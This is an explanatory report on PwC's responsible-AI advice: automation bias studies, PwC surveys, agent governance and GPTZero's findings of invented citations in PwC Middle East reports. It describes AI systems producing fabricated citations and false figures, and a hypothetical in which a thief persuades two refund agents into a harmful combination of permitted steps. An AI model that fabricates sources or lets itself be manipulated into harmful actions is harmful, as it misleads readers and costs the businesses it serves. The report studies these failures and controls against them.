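Many researchers worry that fluent writing makes errors harder to catch. A model can state a wrong figure as confidently as a right one, without the hesitation a colleague would show when unsure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, also occurs when the machine writes no prose. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

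Experience in the subject helped, but not enough. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that residents further along in their training had much lower odds of automation bias. A general course on AI cannot supply knowledge of the subject. An agent who has handled refunds for ten years may catch a rule the AI invented that a new colleague with an AI certificate would miss.

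People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. An explanation without sources can increase that reliance by making an answer seem complete.

### Adding technical checks

The usual reply to these findings is that nobody has to rely on training alone. Golbin and her co-authors had recommended using software alongside well-trained people, and she did not claim in the interview that training was enough.

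Retrieval-augmented generation is a common technical measure. The software searches a set of approved documents, puts the relevant passages into the prompt and tells the model to answer from them. This supplies the facts the model would otherwise guess, but it fails if the approved documents are wrong, as they would be if the retailer had kept both refund policies.

Another measure, semantic entropy, compares the meanings of several answers the model gives to the same question. Answers that disagree suggest the model is guessing. The method misses errors that the model repeats every time. Ordinary software can check amounts and dates by comparing the draft with the order record.

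Suppose 20 of the retailer's 400 weekly drafts contain an error. If staff catch half of them, ten wrong replies go out, or 2.5%, which is over the 2% limit. If software first catches 12 and staff catch half of the remaining eight, four go out. Four may be too low, because the errors that the software misses are probably harder to spot. The retailer could check how many errors its staff catch by planting known ones in a few drafts each week, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and removing any that staff miss before the replies reach customers.

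## August 2024 to 2026: slow adoption, AI agents and PwC's own errors

Few companies had a full set of checks on their AI in 2024, by their own account. That April, PwC surveyed 1,001 US executives in six industries, half in business roles and half in technology. VentureBeat reported that 73% used generative AI or planned to, but only 58% had started to assess the risks of AI. More than 80% reported progress on the 11 capabilities PwC asked about, which included staff training, data privacy, cybersecurity, model testing, vendor checks and monitoring. Only 11% claimed to have all 11 in place, and PwC suspected that many of those were overestimating.

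At least 15% of the executives therefore worked for companies that used or planned to use generative AI but had not begun to assess its risks. Some of these companies still had time, because PwC's 73% includes companies that were only planning to use it.

### The Tech Brew interview

Golbin Blumenfeld also doubted the survey's numbers, saying in August 2024 that they "don't always match our experiences" with clients, according to Tech Brew's *Companies are lagging on responsible AI safeguards, PwC report finds*. She thought some companies were looking at the risks "a bit myopically" by assuming that a cybersecurity program, a privacy program or an older risk department amounted to a responsible AI program.

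The furniture retailer's security team, for example, could keep every intruder out of the complaints system without checking whether a draft reply contains an invented refund rule. PwC's own list made the confusion easier because three of its 11 capabilities are data privacy, data governance and cybersecurity. A company could report progress on these with work it had begun long before it used AI.

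PwC also asked what kept companies from investing in responsible AI. The most common answer, from 29%, was the difficulty of quantifying how much risk it removes. Another 15% said it was not a budget priority, and 15% said their leaders were unclear about its value. Golbin Blumenfeld told Tech Brew that companies needed better ways to measure that value. She was encouraged that executives saw less conflict between responsible AI and keeping up with competitors than she had expected. She said companies had acted mostly because of bad press in the past, but now the concern came from many parts of an organization.

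Her colleague Jennifer Kosar told VentureBeat that six months earlier it had been acceptable for companies to start some AI projects without a responsible AI strategy, because they were small and internal. Golbin had been stricter in 2021, when she criticized teams for putting models into production and waiting to see what happened.

### What the 2025 survey measured

PwC surveyed 310 US business leaders at director level or above between September 26 and October 2, 2025. It named Golbin Blumenfeld as a contact for the results, which were much more positive. PwC reported that 58% said responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency, 61% placed their companies in the two most mature of four stages, and 56% said technical teams led the work.

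The 58% figure reflects executives' opinions about what is possible. PwC asked which benefits organizations "can gain" from responsible AI, so an executive could choose "improved return" without having measured it, or even without having a program. In an interview about the survey, PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), Kosar said more accurately that such initiatives "can enhance" returns. But she also said executives were already seeing business results, and answers to that question are not evidence of this.

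The 61% figure comes from executives rating their own companies, and Golbin Blumenfeld's 2024 warning applies to it at least as strongly. In 2025 PwC asked executives to choose a stage, which leaves more room for a flattering answer than its 2024 questions about specific capabilities. Half of the executives named turning principles into working processes as a top obstacle. Kosar added that only half had effectively tackled an inventory of their AI uses, which she called the most basic step. A company that does not know where it uses AI can hardly have embedded responsible AI in its operations.

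PwC then compared the stages, using groups of 86, 102 and 65 people. In the "strategic" group, the most advanced, 78% called their companies very effective at defining and communicating priorities for responsible AI, compared with 35% in the "training" group. The margins of error for these figures are roughly 9 and 12 percentage points, even if the samples were random. The gap is too wide to be chance, but each respondent both chose the company's stage and rated its effectiveness, and an optimist would rate it highly on both. PwC also reported that 69% of the strategic group had testing for AI agents "in place or planned", which is about 59 people, including some whose companies had only planned it.

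PwC asked different people different questions in the two surveys, and half of the 2024 sample worked in technology roles, so the results don't show a rise from 11% of companies to 61% in 18 months.

### A simulation of the value of responsible AI

Golbin Blumenfeld had by then worked on the measurement problem herself. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) compared two sets of companies over five years. The first set spent just enough on safeguards to comply with its industry's rules, while the second spent a further 10% of its AI budget on a fuller program. The second set had as few as half the harmful incidents, with revenues up to 3.5% higher and valuations up to 4% higher. After an incident, its companies recovered to 90% of their earlier value in seven weeks, compared with 25 weeks for the first set.

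These companies are hypothetical. The authors built a model with 22 variables and ran tens of thousands of scenarios through it. They had data for some variables, such as how many companies use AI, and relied on assumptions by PwC's experts for others. Because the effectiveness of responsible AI is one of the variables, the model can show what would follow if responsible AI programs work, but not whether they do. The authors acknowledged that their results "may be directional rather than exact".

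The results depend heavily on the assumed rate of incidents. People reported 233 incidents to a public database in 2024, and dividing that number by about one million organizations that use AI gives a rate of 0.02% a year. The rate rises a hundredfold, to 2%, under the assumptions that the database receives only one in ten publicized incidents and that unpublicized incidents are ten times as common as publicized ones.

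At an incident rate of 2% a year, a company has roughly a 10% chance of at least one incident in five years, and halving the rate cuts that to about 5%. A board might well pay for that reduction. At 0.02% a year, halving the rate cuts the five-year chance from about one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the same board might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. The true rate may be close to the paper's figure, since companies have strong reasons to keep incidents quiet, but nobody has measured it.

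Williams, Mediratta and Chen were less careful in the later *Architecting agentic AI for scale and trust from the start*, where they restated the recovery times as a finding about companies in general. Two of the three work for PwC Australia. PwC could test the claim properly by recording clients' incidents and repair costs before and after the clients set up a program.

The study's practical advice is better than its numbers. Golbin-Blumenfeld and her co-authors describe an unnamed airline whose risk, business and technology leaders planned its AI work together. The leaders limited generative AI to internal productivity tools and ruled out any use that could affect passenger or employee safety. This is a practical answer to her 2021 question of whether to build something at all.

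### Three lines of defense

PwC prefers to structure this kind of decision around three lines of defense. At the furniture retailer, the first line would be the service department and the engineers who build the drafting tool, test it and correct its errors. The second line would be risk and compliance staff, who set the 2% limit on wrong replies and can stop the launch. The third line, internal audit, would sample replies some months later and check whether the other two groups did what they promised. The division matters because engineers with a launch date have a reason to interpret a borderline test result generously.

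PwC presented its finding that technical teams lead responsible AI at 56% of companies as an example of the three-line model. The finding fits the model poorly, because PwC had asked which function has primary responsibility for responsible AI and AI governance, and in the model the second line governs. If the teams that build AI also govern it, independent review may be weak or missing.

In support of the change, PwC argues that committees become a bottleneck when they have to review every system, and that builders are closest to the decisions. This is a good reason to let engineers handle routine checks, but not to let them approve their own launches. Two months earlier, Golbin Blumenfeld and colleagues had warned that oversight confined to technology, legal or compliance staff would be hard to spread through a company. They accepted that a technology chief could lead, provided that risk,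 security and business leaders shared the work.

### Governing AI agents

AI agents strain this structure further because they carry out multi-step tasks and can act through other software. The 2025 simulation study mentions agents only in passing, and no known source quotes Golbin Blumenfeld on them in 2025 or 2026. The advice below comes from PwC or from her named colleagues.

Suppose the retailer replaces its drafting tool, which could read an order but never change anything, with an agent that reads a complaint, decides on a refund and pays it. PwC's *Unlocking value with AI agents* (2025), which lists Golbin Blumenfeld as a contact, recommends stricter governance for agents with more autonomy or more critical work. It also recommends giving an agent only the access it needs and having a person approve certain decisions, such as any plane ticket refund above $200.

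A $200 limit is a fixed control, which applies the same test to every payment. A customer who worked out the limit could split a $600 claim into four claims of $150, and the agent would pay all four. The agent might also start accepting claims for ordinary wear, each under $200, after the vendor updates the model. Continuous monitoring would track the total paid to each customer and the total paid each day, and alert someone or suspend the agent when either jumped. PwC recommends this kind of real-time detection, along with detailed logs and regular comparisons between the agent's decisions and people's.

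Someone still has to respond to the alerts, and PwC warned that employees under pressure may skip even easy review steps. This is consistent with the studies of doctors who accepted a model's wrong answers.

Kosar argued against relying on traditional audits during a 2025 panel at TEDAI, a San Francisco conference. In PwC's recording of the panel, *How do you govern AI globally?* (2026), she said that such auditing is expensive and comes after the fact, and that for these systems "it's not going to work". She favored continuous auditing and monitoring, though she conceded that existing methods were not yet quite fit for the purpose. She also wanted companies to invite outside reviews voluntarily and more often. Her own team sells such reviews.

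Agents that work in a chain can pass mistakes along. In PwC's *How do you win the game of AI telephone?* (2025), Bivek Sharma, PwC UK's chief AI officer, compared this to the children's game of telephone. If each of eight agents is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects their errors, the chain is right only about 85% of the time. Sharma proposes "governance-as-code", in which software checks the work at each handoff between agents.

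Such checks can still miss a harmful combination of permitted steps. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) argue in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* that the main weakness is in the handoffs between systems. At the retailer, one agent might have permission to change a delivery address and another to send replacements for broken furniture. A thief who persuaded both would receive a free sofa without either agent exceeding its authority.

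PwC's most detailed proposal, *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (July 2026), recommends giving each agent its own verified identity and permissions that expire when a project ends. It also recommends applying the narrower set of permissions when one agent calls another, and barring agents from making decisions alone about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal.

PwC also advised companies to increase human oversight as agents become more autonomous. This is prudent, but it takes up people's time, and saving that time is the main reason to give an agent autonomy. A company would have to focus its reviewers on the highest-stakes decisions and check only a sample of the rest. Neither of PwC's two guides to agents gives incident rates from companies that followed the advice, so the controls are sensible engineering practice, but there isn't much evidence yet of how well they work.

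### Invented sources in PwC Middle East reports

In July 2026 PwC's own use of AI came under scrutiny. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four reports published between 2024 and 2026 by PwC Middle East, a separate member firm of the PwC network. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and checks citations, so it profits from finding errors. But International Accounting Bulletin reported that the Financial Times had verified GPTZero's research, and that the PwC reports were meant to help partners win consulting work.

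GPTZero classed four citations as fake under a strict definition that gave authors the benefit of the doubt. One was a 2024 paper on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh that GPTZero could not find in the journal or anywhere else. Many other citations led to real pages that did not support the claim. For example, PwC Middle East stated that China had 13 million public charging points in 2024, but the figure in the cited source was 3.58 million. In a guide to AI agents for Gulf executives, the firm cited a news article for a PwC survey that the article did not mention.

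The worst case was *Transforming Governance*, a 2025 report promoting a PwC framework called "Citizen Pulse". PwC Middle East wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. GPTZero checked the sources for all four and found no mention of the framework. It did find some evidence that PwC Australia had run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023, so the name may not be made up, but there is still no public evidence that the four governments adopted the framework.

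The evidence that AI caused the errors varies in strength. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance*, but that is an estimate by the company's own product. One web address in another report ended in a ChatGPT tag, which proves that somebody used ChatGPT to find a source, an acceptable practice, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text. The invented paper is stronger evidence, because people rarely make up a full citation by accident. GPTZero also found ordinary human mistakes, such as a duplicated paragraph and a missing reference, and concluded that nobody had fully checked the reports before publication.

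GPTZero showed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity have since repeated some of the false claims from the report on charging networks. The OECD, whose data the 2025 simulation used, logged the case in its AI incident monitor as *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026).

PwC Middle East replied that it took accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). It said it had quality control processes, consistent with its approach to responsible AI, and expected all staff to follow them. It did not explain how the errors came to be published. The reply is also too narrow, because a new footnote cannot support the Citizen Pulse claim unless the four governments use the framework. EY and KPMG had withdrawn reports after similar findings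 by GPTZero, and Deloitte had refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government.

PwC recommends controls to its clients that would have applied directly.

| Recommended control | What it would have required | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI uses | A record that staff used AI to research or draft public reports | No error directly, but editors would have known which drafts needed closer checks |
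| Risk intake and tiering | A stricter review for any report that names governments as users of a PwC product | The Citizen Pulse claims |
| Training | Examples of invented but plausible citations | The Riyadh paper |
| Testing and monitoring | A person who opens every source and compares it with the claim | The charging figure and the survey citation |
| Internal audit | A check on a sample of published reports each year | The pattern across four reports |

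*Transforming Governance* has 17 references, and at five minutes each an editor could have checked them all in under an hour and a half. The Corporate Governance Institute's *PwC screwed up with AI; it's happening with too many big firms* blamed the lack of a thorough and enforced rulebook. PwC Middle East said it already had rules, so it more probably failed to enforce them. In 2024, Golbin Blumenfeld had described a similar gap between the programs companies reported and what PwC found when it worked with them.

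No known source connects her with the four reports. She works for the US firm, and GPTZero does not mention her.

### AI in PwC's audits

Cohn's report on human oversight of AI in PwC's audits came out eight weeks after the GPTZero findings. In *AI agents are here* (2025), an article on finance and reporting, PwC had already described agents as part of how it maintains quality.

Audits have protections that marketing reports lack. Auditors must document their evidence, a second partner reviews the audits of listed American companies, and regulators inspect a sample of the files. Someone is therefore more likely to question an invented source in an audit than in a report on electric vehicles. But much still depends on whether the human reviewer checks the sources. An auditor who reads an AI's summary of a lease without opening the lease could approve a false figure, just as someone at PwC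 Middle East approved footnotes without following the links.
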